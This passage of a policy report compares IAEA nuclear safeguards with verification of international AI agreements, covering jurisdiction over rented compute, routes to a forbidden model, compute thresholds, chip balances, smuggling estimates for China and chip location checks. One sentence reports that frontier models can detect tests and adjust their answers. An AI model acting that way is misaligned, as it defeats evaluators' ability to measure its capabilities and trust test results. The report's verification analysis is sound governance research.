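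The count leaves out undetected violations. If six countries had built secret plants and inspectors had found three, the public record would contain three attempts, all detected. Baker acknowledges this problem and gives two reasons to think that few such secrets exist. Countries usually want others to know about their nuclear weapons, for deterrence and prestige, and new governments often reveal what old ones hid. These are good reasons to doubt that many countries have secret finished arsenals, but they are less convincing for programmes that are unfinished or were quietly dropped. They also apply poorly to AI, because a government or firm can profit from a secretly trained model without telling anyone about it.

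The strongest system is also slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the countries with both agreements, almost as many as the 63 for 2025.

### The dispute over treating countries differently

The State-level concept caused a serious dispute in June 2012, after eight years in use under that name. At a Board meeting that month, several governments complained that they did not understand what the IAEA's Secretariat (its staff) was doing. Russia accused the Secretariat of making safeguards decisions "behind closed doors".

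Mayhew, who interviewed diplomats and former officials, traces the quarrel to several causes. In 2011 the Board had found Syria in non-compliance, based largely on American intelligence, which made some governments uneasy about where the IAEA got its information. A senior official had also presented the concept in a 2010 speech in a way that made a gradual change sound like a new policy. The IAEA had used the phrase "information-driven safeguards", which some governments took to mean that foreign intelligence would drive the conclusions. It dropped the phrase after 2011.

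The critics argued that judgements about individual countries would be subjective, and that the IAEA could use them to discriminate. They feared that interested governments would steer inspectors by choosing which information to give them. Some also suspected the IAEA of indirectly introducing the Additional Protocol's measures in countries that had never accepted it.

The IAEA Secretariat's first written answer, in August 2013, was poorly received, and senior officials contradicted one another about basic terms. The Secretariat then spent a year collecting governments' questions and answering them in technical meetings. Its 2014 document was better received, including by some critics. In it, the Secretariat responded to the charges of bias and overreach by insisting that it would use factual criteria and stay within its existing legal powers. It also promised to test outside information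 before acting on it.

Russia was not fully satisfied, and at a symposium in October 2014 its representative, Grigory Berdennikov, objected that governments were expected to "simply trust the Secretariat's choice of information". He warned that the IAEA could become a supranational body for collecting and analysing intelligence.

Mayhew considers the fear of manipulation unfounded. He points to the forged documents about Iraq, and adds that an allegation is only useful to the IAEA if it names a place inspectors can visit. This is a good answer to the charge that the IAEA would believe false tips, but it is weaker against the charge that the tips are selective, because accurate tips can still be one-sided. If Country A's rivals have excellent satellites and Country B's rivals have none, inspectors will receive more leads about Country A even if both countries are hiding the same amount. An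 AI assessor that relied on American intelligence would probably learn more about China than about the United States.

### Plans that outsiders cannot check

Supporters of safeguards make a criticism that may be harder to answer. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) point out in *A Four-Dimensional Picture of Nuclear Safeguards and Safeguards Culture* that the IAEA does not share its approach to a country, or its annual plan, with that country. Under the older system, national regulators and plant operators could read the list of checks for each type of facility. The Secretariat also measured its own performance against the list and reported the results to member countries.

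The newer system has no equivalent that outsiders can use. Bytchkov and Carlson conclude that member countries have no information to judge the quality of a tailored approach, and that the IAEA still needs a way to evaluate the approach's effectiveness that those countries can follow. Governments cannot see whether internal reviewers catch poor plans.

Publishing the plans would also let a government see which steps inspectors would skip that year and choose those steps. An AI assessor could instead let independent evaluators read the plans in confidence. It could also give its analysts files on invented countries, some with a hidden programme, and publish how many of the programmes they found and how often they raised a false alarm.

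## What counts as a country's AI development, and what would have to be checked

An assessor judging Country A first has to decide which AI activity belongs to it. Suppose one of Country A's firms rents 150,000 H100e in Country B and trains a model there without the approval the agreement requires. A cloud company from Country C owns the chips and runs the data centre. When training ends, the firm copies the weights to its own servers in Country A. Each of the three governments could say the run was someone else's responsibility.

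### Territory, jurisdiction and control

An agreement could assign the run by territory, by legal jurisdiction or by control.

| Basis | Who answers for the run | What the rule misses | What it can count twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Country B | Work that a country's firms do abroad | Very little, since each chip is in one place |
| Jurisdiction | Countries A, B and C | Projects abroad that a government directs through companies with no legal tie to it | Chips whose host, owner and user come from different countries |
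| Control | Whoever can direct the chips, here mainly the firms from A and C | Chips whose real controller the assessor cannot identify | Chips over which several parties have a say |

Territory is the simplest basis, and the host government can let inspectors in. But a territorial rule would count nothing against Country A, although its firm trained the model and now has the weights.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, explain that international law lets a country claim jurisdiction, the legal authority to regulate, over what happens on its territory and over its own citizens and companies abroad. Country B therefore has authority over the building, Country C over the cloud company and Country A over the developer. If each of them added the 150,000 H100e to its national total, they would together count the same compute three times, as 450,000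 H100e.

Overlaps like this are common. Richardson and colleagues gathered public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value, which the study uses as a rough measure of computing capacity. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of the value was 56%.

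The study also cites an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48% of the rest, they operate another 22% of the world total abroad. An assessment of the United States would then cover 54% of the world's capacity if it counted only by territory, or about 76% if it also included American operators abroad. The host countries would count the extra 22% as well. The calculation is rough because it combines two different measures and the dataset lists no operator for 36% of the value, but it shows that the choice of rule can greatly change a country's total. According to Richardson and colleagues, earlier comparisons of national computing capacity mostly counted by territory.

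Control means being able to decide what the chips do. Richardson and colleagues note that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which also depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty, which rests on jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which requires being able to see and direct what the computers, networks and power supply are doing. In the example, Country B could cut off the electricity but might not know what the chips were running. The cloud company could end the lease, and the developer chose the code. A rule based on control would cover a secret project that a government ran abroad through a shell company, provided the assessor could prove the connection.

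Nuclear agreements use all three terms. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) covers a country's peaceful nuclear work wherever any one of them applies. The IAEA later described this text as a shift from covering particular facilities to covering the full fuel cycle. The terms overlap, but this causes few problems because they determine what a country must place under safeguards, while separate accounts record where each batch of material is.

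An AI agreement could separate the two in the same way. It could require every country with a claim to the activity to report it, but count each chip only where it is located and record each training run under its developer. Countries A, B and C would then all have to report the run, but the chips would appear only in Country B's total, and Country A would be responsible for the missing approval. The assessor could also compare the three reports, which should match.

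*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has a similarly broad scope. In this draft treaty by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, each country promises not to develop such AI by any means, and to prevent others from doing so within its "borders and jurisdictions".

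The example also complicates the premise that a country's total capability matters most. In a crisis, Country B could seize the chips on its soil, and Country A could lose access to them overnight but would keep the model. A single national total would hide this difference, so an assessor would need to report chips at home, chips rented abroad and trained models separately.

### The routes to a forbidden model

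The IAEA lists the routes a country could take to a nuclear weapon. An acquisition path analysis for AI would similarly list the routes to a model that breaks the agreement, such as one whose developer used more than 100,000 H100e without approval.

The four checks of Baker and colleagues, shown in the second column of the table below, are part of the list. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start instead from the principle that any capacity large enough to break the agreement must be under a control regime. They derive three problems from it: *escape*, in which someone uses monitored chips for a violation; *uncontrolled acquisition*, in which new chips never reach a monitored site; and *hidden capacity*, in which existing chips remain outside the regime.

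| Route | Check that should catch it | Problem | Could inspectors find it at one site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a training run as weather modelling | Declared uses took place as declared | Escape | Yes |
| Declare a model honestly and hope nobody notices that it breaks a rule | Declared uses comply with the rules | Escape | Yes, if they can test the model |
| Train on declared chips reported as idle | No undeclared uses of declared clusters | Escape | Yes |
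| Split one run across several declared sites | No undeclared uses of declared clusters | Escape | No |
| Put extra chips in an unlisted part of a declared data centre | No undeclared clusters | Hidden capacity | Yes |
| Keep existing chips back when the agreement begins | No undeclared clusters | Hidden capacity | No |
| Divert new chips to a secret site | No undeclared clusters | Uncontrolled acquisition | No |
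| Rent chips in another country | No undeclared clusters, if rented chips must be declared | Escape if the host takes part, otherwise hidden capacity | No |

Inspectors can mostly work site by site to check whether records of declared use are accurate and whether declared models have the properties the rules require. A required property might be a low score on a test of weapons knowledge, or training data that contains no prohibited biological sequences. Inspectors can also look for hidden use of declared chips at each site, but they have to examine the sites together to recognise a run split across several of them.

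A national view is indispensable when searching for undeclared clusters. Baker and colleagues distinguish clusters inside known data centres, which inspectors can look for during their visits, from standalone clusters, which those visits would miss.

A whole-state assessment of one country would require information from other countries, whether or not anyone was assessing them, because two of the routes can't be checked with national information alone. The assessor has to know how many new chips the manufacturers shipped to notice that some have gone missing, and most of the manufacturers are in other countries. It also needs help from the host country or the cloud company to learn of a run on rented chips abroad.

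Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements by the problem each measure would solve. They found that the proposals concentrate on preventing escape and give less attention to acquisition and hidden capacity. Most of the design work has therefore gone into escape, the problem that inspections of known sites can best solve.

The three problems affect one another. If an assessor tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, it would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. But a mistake in that search would have lasting effects, because a government that hid 100,000 chips could use them for years without buying more.

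A path analysis also has to estimate how long each route would take. The IAEA estimates that a country with plutonium metal could turn it into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, while a country starting from low-enriched uranium would need 3 to 12 months. The equivalent for AI is the time between a decision to cheat and a finished model. Baker and colleagues estimate that frontier development takes several months of computing. A country whose chips are already running needs only that long, so its declared data centres are the shortest route, and inspectors would have to check them most often. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving existing chips in place may give other countries too little warning, and estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them.

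### A significant quantity for AI

Nuclear inspectors know roughly how much missing material would be serious. The IAEA calls this amount a "significant quantity" and sets it at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. An AI assessor needs a comparable threshold to tell a serious gap in a country's accounts from a trivial one.

The most direct measure of a country's AI development would be what its models can do, but people often discover a model's capabilities only after its developer has trained or even released it (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that a test can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Rost also cites evidence that frontier models can detect tests with up to 80% accuracy and that they adjust their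 answers, a problem that inspectors measuring plutonium do not have.

Most proposals therefore use the amount of computing instead. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, four set numerical limits on training: the MIRI draft, Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column of the table shows how many H100s, running at half their rated speed, would reach each ban's threshold in 90 days.

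| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | H100s needed to reach the ban in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | 10²² | about 260 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none given | about 2,600 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | about 260,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | about 260,000 |

The highest ban is a thousand times the lowest. With a ban at 10²⁷ operations, an assessor would look for enormous facilities, of which a country can have only a few. A few hundred chips in an ordinary building would be enough to violate a ban at 10²⁴, and a site that small is far below the size at which satellites can reliably pick out a data centre. By comparison, Country A's limit of 100,000 H100e would allow a run of about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

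Some proposals also limit how fast a developer may compute. Miotti and colleagues set this limit at 10¹⁹ operations per second, or roughly 10,000 H100s. At that speed, a run would take more than three years to reach their ban threshold of 10²⁷ operations, so the speed limit is in practice the stricter rule. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. At half its rated speed, a 16-H100 cluster would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only two weeks to reach 10²², where their monitoring of training begins.

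A low threshold covers more of the dangerous work and more of the harmless work. Scher and colleagues note that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so their ban would rule out new training on the scale of a model that anyone could already download in 2025. They chose a low number as a precaution, because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. For the same reason, none of the four numbers has a physical basis like that of the IAEA's 8 kg.

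### Why the threshold keeps falling

The computing needed for a given AI capability shrinks as developers find better algorithms and data, whereas a significant quantity of plutonium stays the same from year to year. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year, though current progress may be faster or slower. At that rate, a model that needed 100,000 H100e when Country A joined the agreement would need about 3,700 three years later. A threshold of 10²⁷ would have to fall to 10²⁴ in a little over six years to keep covering the same capability.

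Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. Negotiators could plan for a steady decline by writing a schedule of lower thresholds into the agreement, but they could not know in advance when a new invention would arrive, and the inventor might keep it secret.

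Better hardware also makes hidden capacity harder to detect. Counting in H100-equivalents corrects for faster chips, but as chips improve, the same number of equivalents fits into a smaller building and uses less power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden capacity is the first of their three problems to become unmanageable as the threshold falls. Monitored chips remain under observation however low the threshold is, while hidden sites become smaller and harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

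Distributed training, in which several sites train one model, weakens any per-site limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together do a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites. Partly for this reason, it recommends tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) found that the draft treaty's definition of a cluster was too weak against training spread over many small sites, and tightened it.

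Distributed training makes a whole-state assessment more necessary and harder, because the assessor has to add up computing from many more sites. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a fixed level of capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced development, so that governments have time to prepare defences before others catch up. On this view, an assessor's clean result for Country A would be valid only for a stated threshold and year, and a result from three years ago would offer little reassurance.

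### Whether AI has anything like fissile material

Critics of the comparison with the IAEA argue that nuclear safeguards work because a bomb requires a rare physical material. They say AI consists of code and weights, which someone can copy in minutes, and the knowledge of people who can change jobs or countries. If they are right, an assessor would have nothing to weigh or count.

Belfield replies that this is true of the finished model but not of the process that creates it. Frontier training needs huge quantities of scarce equipment and electricity, and inspectors could monitor a training run much as they monitor uranium enrichment. Belfield also counts 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' control list, but only one to three for many steps in making AI chips. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines for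 the most advanced chips, and three firms make the high-speed memory.

The reply is convincing for large training runs, but chips still differ from plutonium because they are reusable tools rather than the explosive material itself. A cluster can train a forbidden model and then forecast the weather, and an inspector who later counts its chips will find all of them in place. IAEA inspectors found uranium particles in Iran years after the work had ended, but a chip carries no such residue of an old training run. An assessor therefore needs reliable records of what the chips did as well as a count.

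Chemical weapons control may offer a closer comparison. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sorts chemicals with both peaceful and military uses by risk and inspects the sites that handle them. The regime also controls precursors, the ingredients that could be used to make a weapon. AI chips resemble precursors because most of their uses are lawful and a violation depends on what the owner makes with them.

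Counting chips also misses some AI development. Baker and colleagues exclude small, specialised models and small-scale use of powerful ones from their framework, though they admit that a frontier model might be dangerous even if few people run it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. A country could also skip the expensive initial training by downloading or stealing another developer's weights. It would then need only post-training, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to new tasks. Scher and colleagues would cap post-training at 10²³ operations, a tenth of their limit for new models. About 26 H100s could do that much in 90 days.

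Belfield accepts that the case for controlling chips would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or distributed training became practical. To address the first possibility, Scher and colleagues propose restricting research as well as computing. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and they would monitor compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. This would cover some of what a chip count misses, but the assessor would have to track what scientists work on, which is more intrusive than counting chips and much harder to define in a treaty.

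## Counting a country's AI chips

Counting a country's chips can show whether any are missing from its declaration, but not what the country did with them. Nuclear inspectors have done this kind of bookkeeping for decades.

### Material unaccounted for

A plant that handles nuclear material closes its books at regular intervals. The operator takes the stock measured at the last closing, adds what has arrived, subtracts what has left, and compares the result with a new measurement. Inspectors call the difference material unaccounted for, or MUF:

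MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant started an accounting period with 500 kg of plutonium, received 300 kg, shipped 280 kg and measured 517 kg at the end, its material unaccounted for (MUF) would be 3 kg.

Even a plant that has diverted nothing rarely has a MUF of exactly zero, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to the insides of pipes. The MUF can also be negative, which means the plant seems to have gained material. Inspectors therefore compare the MUF with the expected measurement error. A MUF of 3 kg is unremarkable if the typical error is 5 kg, but alarming if the typical error is 0.5 kg.

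The method works less well in large plants. If a plant processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a typical error of 1% would be 80 kg, or ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. A thief could take enough for several bombs without producing a suspicious MUF, so inspectors also rely on cameras and seals.

### The terms of a chip balance

Most of the world's AI computing capacity comes from chips made in the past few years. An assessor can therefore set the opening stock at zero and add up everything since. A country's chip balance is then:

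gap = chips made or imported − chips exported − chips retired − chips declared

A positive gap means that, according to the records, the country has chips that nobody declared.

Sellers can supply figures for the first term. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI, estimates chip makers' output mainly from their revenue and average prices. Such estimates can be far off: Epoch AI (2026) cut its figure for one Amazon chip, the Trainium2, from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after accounting for Amazon's disclosures. An assessor who could read the makers' order books would avoid this kind of error.

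Order books can still mislead, because chips are approved, sold, delivered and installed at different times. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped. An assessor who counted export licences would have credited China with chips it didn't have. Even delivered chips may sit in storage. Epoch AI estimates that the American cloud company CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025 but had installed only about 781,000.

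Customs records provide a separate count. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs and production data that, since 2022, 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. But customs categories are broad. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier. AI servers probably explain much of the jump, but the category also includes ordinary computers, and the total does not show whether Malaysia kept the machines. Smugglers also lie on customs forms. In October 2026, Malaysian officers seized 30 AI servers declared as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls*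 (2026).

An assessor can catch some false export records by comparing them with the importing country's records, as the IAEA does with uranium shipments. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with smuggling, but trade records also disagree for innocent reasons, such as countries differing in how they treat goods that only pass through a port. Importers in China may have had less reason to hide the servers because selling the banned chips is legal there, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

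Site inventories provide the declared stock, which may not match imports. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. The gap of 50,000 is 37% of the imports, which is hard to explain as a counting error. The gap does not show where the missing chips went, and in Epoch AI's model, anywhere from none to all of them could have reached China. In November 2026 the US government added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, as Lau and colleagues report.

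Retirements are the hardest part of the count to document. Chips burn out and owners replace old models, but few companies publish how many they retire. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 2022 chips during 2023. A firm could also report working chips as scrap and move them to a hidden site, so an assessor would want to see the scrapped chips or watch the firm destroy them.

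### Why it helps that there are few suppliers

Estimating the supply term is practical because the same few companies help make almost every AI chip. A finished AI chip combines a processor with stacks of fast memory, joined by a specialised process called advanced packaging. TSMC makes most of the advanced processors and also dominates this packaging, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out.

An assessor can check chip sales against purchases of components. If a firm bought enough memory for 1 million chips but reported making 800,000, it would have to explain what happened to the remaining memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents public estimates of how much processor, memory and packaging capacity the leading chip designers use. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today because of its size and complexity.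 If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants.

China is building its own chip industry. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the output of Huawei and nine smaller Chinese makers at about 904,000 H100e. An assessor would need production records from these firms too, and the Chinese government might have an interest in understating their output.

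### Country A's missing 80,000

The figures in this example are invented. Country A has declared 1,000,000 H100e, and an assessor compares this with what suppliers say they delivered.

| Term | H100e | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Made or imported, from supplier records | 1,150,000 | 57,500 |
| Re-exported | −20,000 | treated as exact |
| Retired | −50,000 | 20,000 |
| Declared and counted by inspectors | −1,000,000 | 10,000 |
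| Gap | 80,000 | about 62,000 |

A standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(57,500² + 20,000² + 10,000²) ≈ 61,700

The gap is therefore about 1.3 standard errors. If Country A were hiding nothing, measurement errors alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten, so the assessor cannot treat the gap as proof of cheating. But 80,000 H100e would fill a data centre of about 80 megawatts, or about 93 megawatts at the ratio Epoch AI estimates for a large site in Abilene, Texas.

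If the assessor accepts a false alarm for 5% of honest countries, it should raise an alarm at any gap above 1.645 standard errors, or about 101,000 H100e. For the assessor to have a 95% chance of detecting hidden chips, a country would have to hide another 1.645 standard errors' worth, or about 203,000 H100e in total. This smallest reliably detectable gap is twice the amount for which a developer in Country A needs approval. The thirteenth data centre, with its 100,000 H100e, would set off the alarm only about half the time.

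Even a perfect count at the twelve declared sites would lower the smallest gap an assessor could reliably detect only from 203,000 chips to about 200,000, because most of the uncertainty comes from the supplier records. Cutting the error in those records from 5% to 1% would lower the smallest detectable gap to about 83,000. An assessor with a limited budget should therefore put more inspectors in chip factories before sending more to data centres.

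If the percentage errors stay the same, a country can hide more chips as its stock grows. This could quickly become a problem with Google's chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips and supplies them, shipped 2 million H100e in TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. A 5% error in that figure would be 100,000 H100e, the size of the thirteenth data centre.

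Standard errors also don't account for simple mistakes. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category of "Other" owners, so it had overstated the world total by around 1 million H100e, or about 5%. A similar mistake in a national balance could be mistaken for a huge secret stock of chips.

A more serious problem is that a balance for one country can miss chips smuggled in from another. Suppose a dealer legally buys 80,000 H100e in Country B and smuggles them into Country A. The supplier records assign the chips to Country B, so the gap appears in Country B's balance, not Country A's. An assessor who drew up a balance only for Country A would wrongly clear it. To find the chips, the assessor would need balances for every country through which chips pass.

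### How many chips have a known owner

Researchers already attempt a rough balance of the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million "chips", or 78%, to the companies that own them, though the figures are actually in H100 equivalents (H100e). The data show Chinese customers owning 1.12 million H100e, while ChinaTalk counts nearly 1.5 million chips sold to them of a single Nvidia model, the H20. Those H20s equal about 224,000 H100e, because each has about 15% of an H100's rated speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) also describes Google's 5 million H100e as roughly a quarter of the world's total, which matches a total of about 20 million H100e.

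The rating measures how many calculations a chip can do per second, but running a trained model also depends heavily on memory. ChinaTalk argues that an H20 may be better than an H100 at running trained models. A count in H100e could therefore understate how many users a country's chips can serve.

Of the 4.5 million H100e not traced to a particular company, China accounts for 1.12 million and other owners for about 3.36 million. Many of these other owners are probably smaller cloud companies and government-backed projects. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this capacity and leave on the order of a million H100e unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is too loose to be very useful, since it is ten times the amount for which Country A requires approval. The limit is also no larger than the Oracle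 error.

These ownership figures describe the end of 2025 and will soon be out of date, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also does not cover where the chips are, and it assigns rented chips to the cloud company rather than its customer. To calculate national totals from a list of owners, an assessor would need to find out how many chips each company keeps in each country.

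### Estimating how many chips reached China illegally

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's total computing capacity. The estimate combines two calculations, one based on chips leaving legal trade and the other on chips for sale in China.

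The diversion calculation starts with indictments and news reports, which together allege that about 282,000 H100e were diverted or missing. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed accounts for another 111,000. Epoch AI lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, then scales the result up to allow for undetected smuggling.

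To estimate total diversion from the detected cases, Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of diverted computing capacity is detected, with a median of 25%. (A footnote in the same report gives the range as 10% to 60%.) Nobody has measured the rate, and Epoch AI based its guess partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 130,000 H100e of detected chips had actually reached China, the total would be 520,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.3 million at 10%, and about 160,000 at 80%. Epoch AI's full calculation gives a median of 530,000.

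The resale calculation starts with the number of dealers in China. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors of banned chips, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers for 2024 and between 20 and 200 for 2025, and multiplies these by sales of roughly 200 to 12,000 chips per dealer per year. It allows for higher sales in the months of 2025 when the United States had also banned the H20. It then adds chips that bypass the dealers, which it puts at about 18% of the total. The median estimate is 700,000 chips.

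Epoch AI ran both calculations many times with random values for the uncertain inputs, then averaged the results. It gave more weight to the diversion calculation because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is still closer to the resale figure, because both calculations sometimes produce very high totals that pull the averages up. Averaging also narrows the interval, since a high result from one calculation is often averaged with a low result from the other. The narrower interval is justified only to the extent that the two calculations go wrong for different reasons, but they share several cases and rely on some of the same journalism.

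Two earlier estimates are lower, one by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and one by ChinaTalk. The table shows medians in H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | based on CNAS | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
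| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk's total includes 140,000 H100e for 2024 because it counted each of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as one H100e. Epoch AI's figures are higher mainly because it assumes that smugglers carried more of the newest and fastest chips. The overlap between the three estimates is weaker support than it appears, since ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch AI modelled its resale calculation on the CNAS method. A single new case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro charges became public.

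Public records reveal only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, searched trade data and found 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025 of restricted Nvidia chips, together worth about $13.4 million. That is about 0.5% of the value in the Supermicro case.

ChinaTalk also estimated all the computing capacity available to China, with smuggled chips as one of four sources.

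| Source | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The total of roughly 2.8 million does not subtract chips that have burned out. It falls to about 1.8 million without the chips rented abroad, which a territorial count would assign to their host countries. A second ChinaTalk writer independently estimated the total from the computing Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, and reached about the same figure.

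The estimate is precise enough to show that China has much less computing capacity than the United States. But the interval for the total is 3 million H100e wide, so the estimate could not reveal an undeclared data centre with 100,000 H100e. Legal purchases have the narrowest interval because foreign makers publish their sales. Smuggled and rented chips have the widest intervals, and these are the chips that an assessor of undeclared activity would most want to count.

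### Registries and location checks

A balance can show that chips are missing but not which ones. A chip registry would list every chip's serial number, owner and location, and its managers would update it after each sale or move. An assessor could then ask a company to show them a particular chip.

In November 2026 the Taiwanese company Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips found in a Shanghai data centre. It had shipped the rack legally to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The serial numbers identified the customer, but only after the rack had been found. Malaysia's trade minister meanwhile asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian customers so that the authorities could monitor where the chips went.

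Smugglers can change a label, so a reliable registry would also need a way to identify the chip itself. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that relies on modern chips' ability to prove their identity cryptographically. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip sends back a reply that only it can sign, and the server measures how long the exchange takes.

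The delay before a chip replies to a server limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,700 km from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least 37 milliseconds to answer a server there.

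A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, unless someone has extracted its secret key, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away, because the network may be congested. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, which then looks the same as one that has burned out or is sitting in a warehouse. Inspectors would have to check unresponsive chips in person, which they may not have the legal power to do. Location checks also don't show what a chip is computing.

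The US Congress is close to requiring something of this kind. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Members introduced the act in May 2025, and it passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. On 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not passed the bill as of 4 December 2026, so the act was not yet law.

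An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. But on 30 November, Nvidia said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for US government audits.

These measures would give the US government better information about other countries than they have about the United States. The act covers only chips that leave the United States, so it would not help a foreign or international assessor count the 72% of AI computing capacity located there. It also would not cover the chips that Huawei makes and sells in China.

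## Finding data centres that were not declared

A chip balance might show that 80,000 H100e are missing from Country A's declaration, but not where they are, so an assessor has to search the country for them. Most of the available sources measure something that a data centre needs, such as a building, electricity or cooling equipment, but many other businesses need those too.

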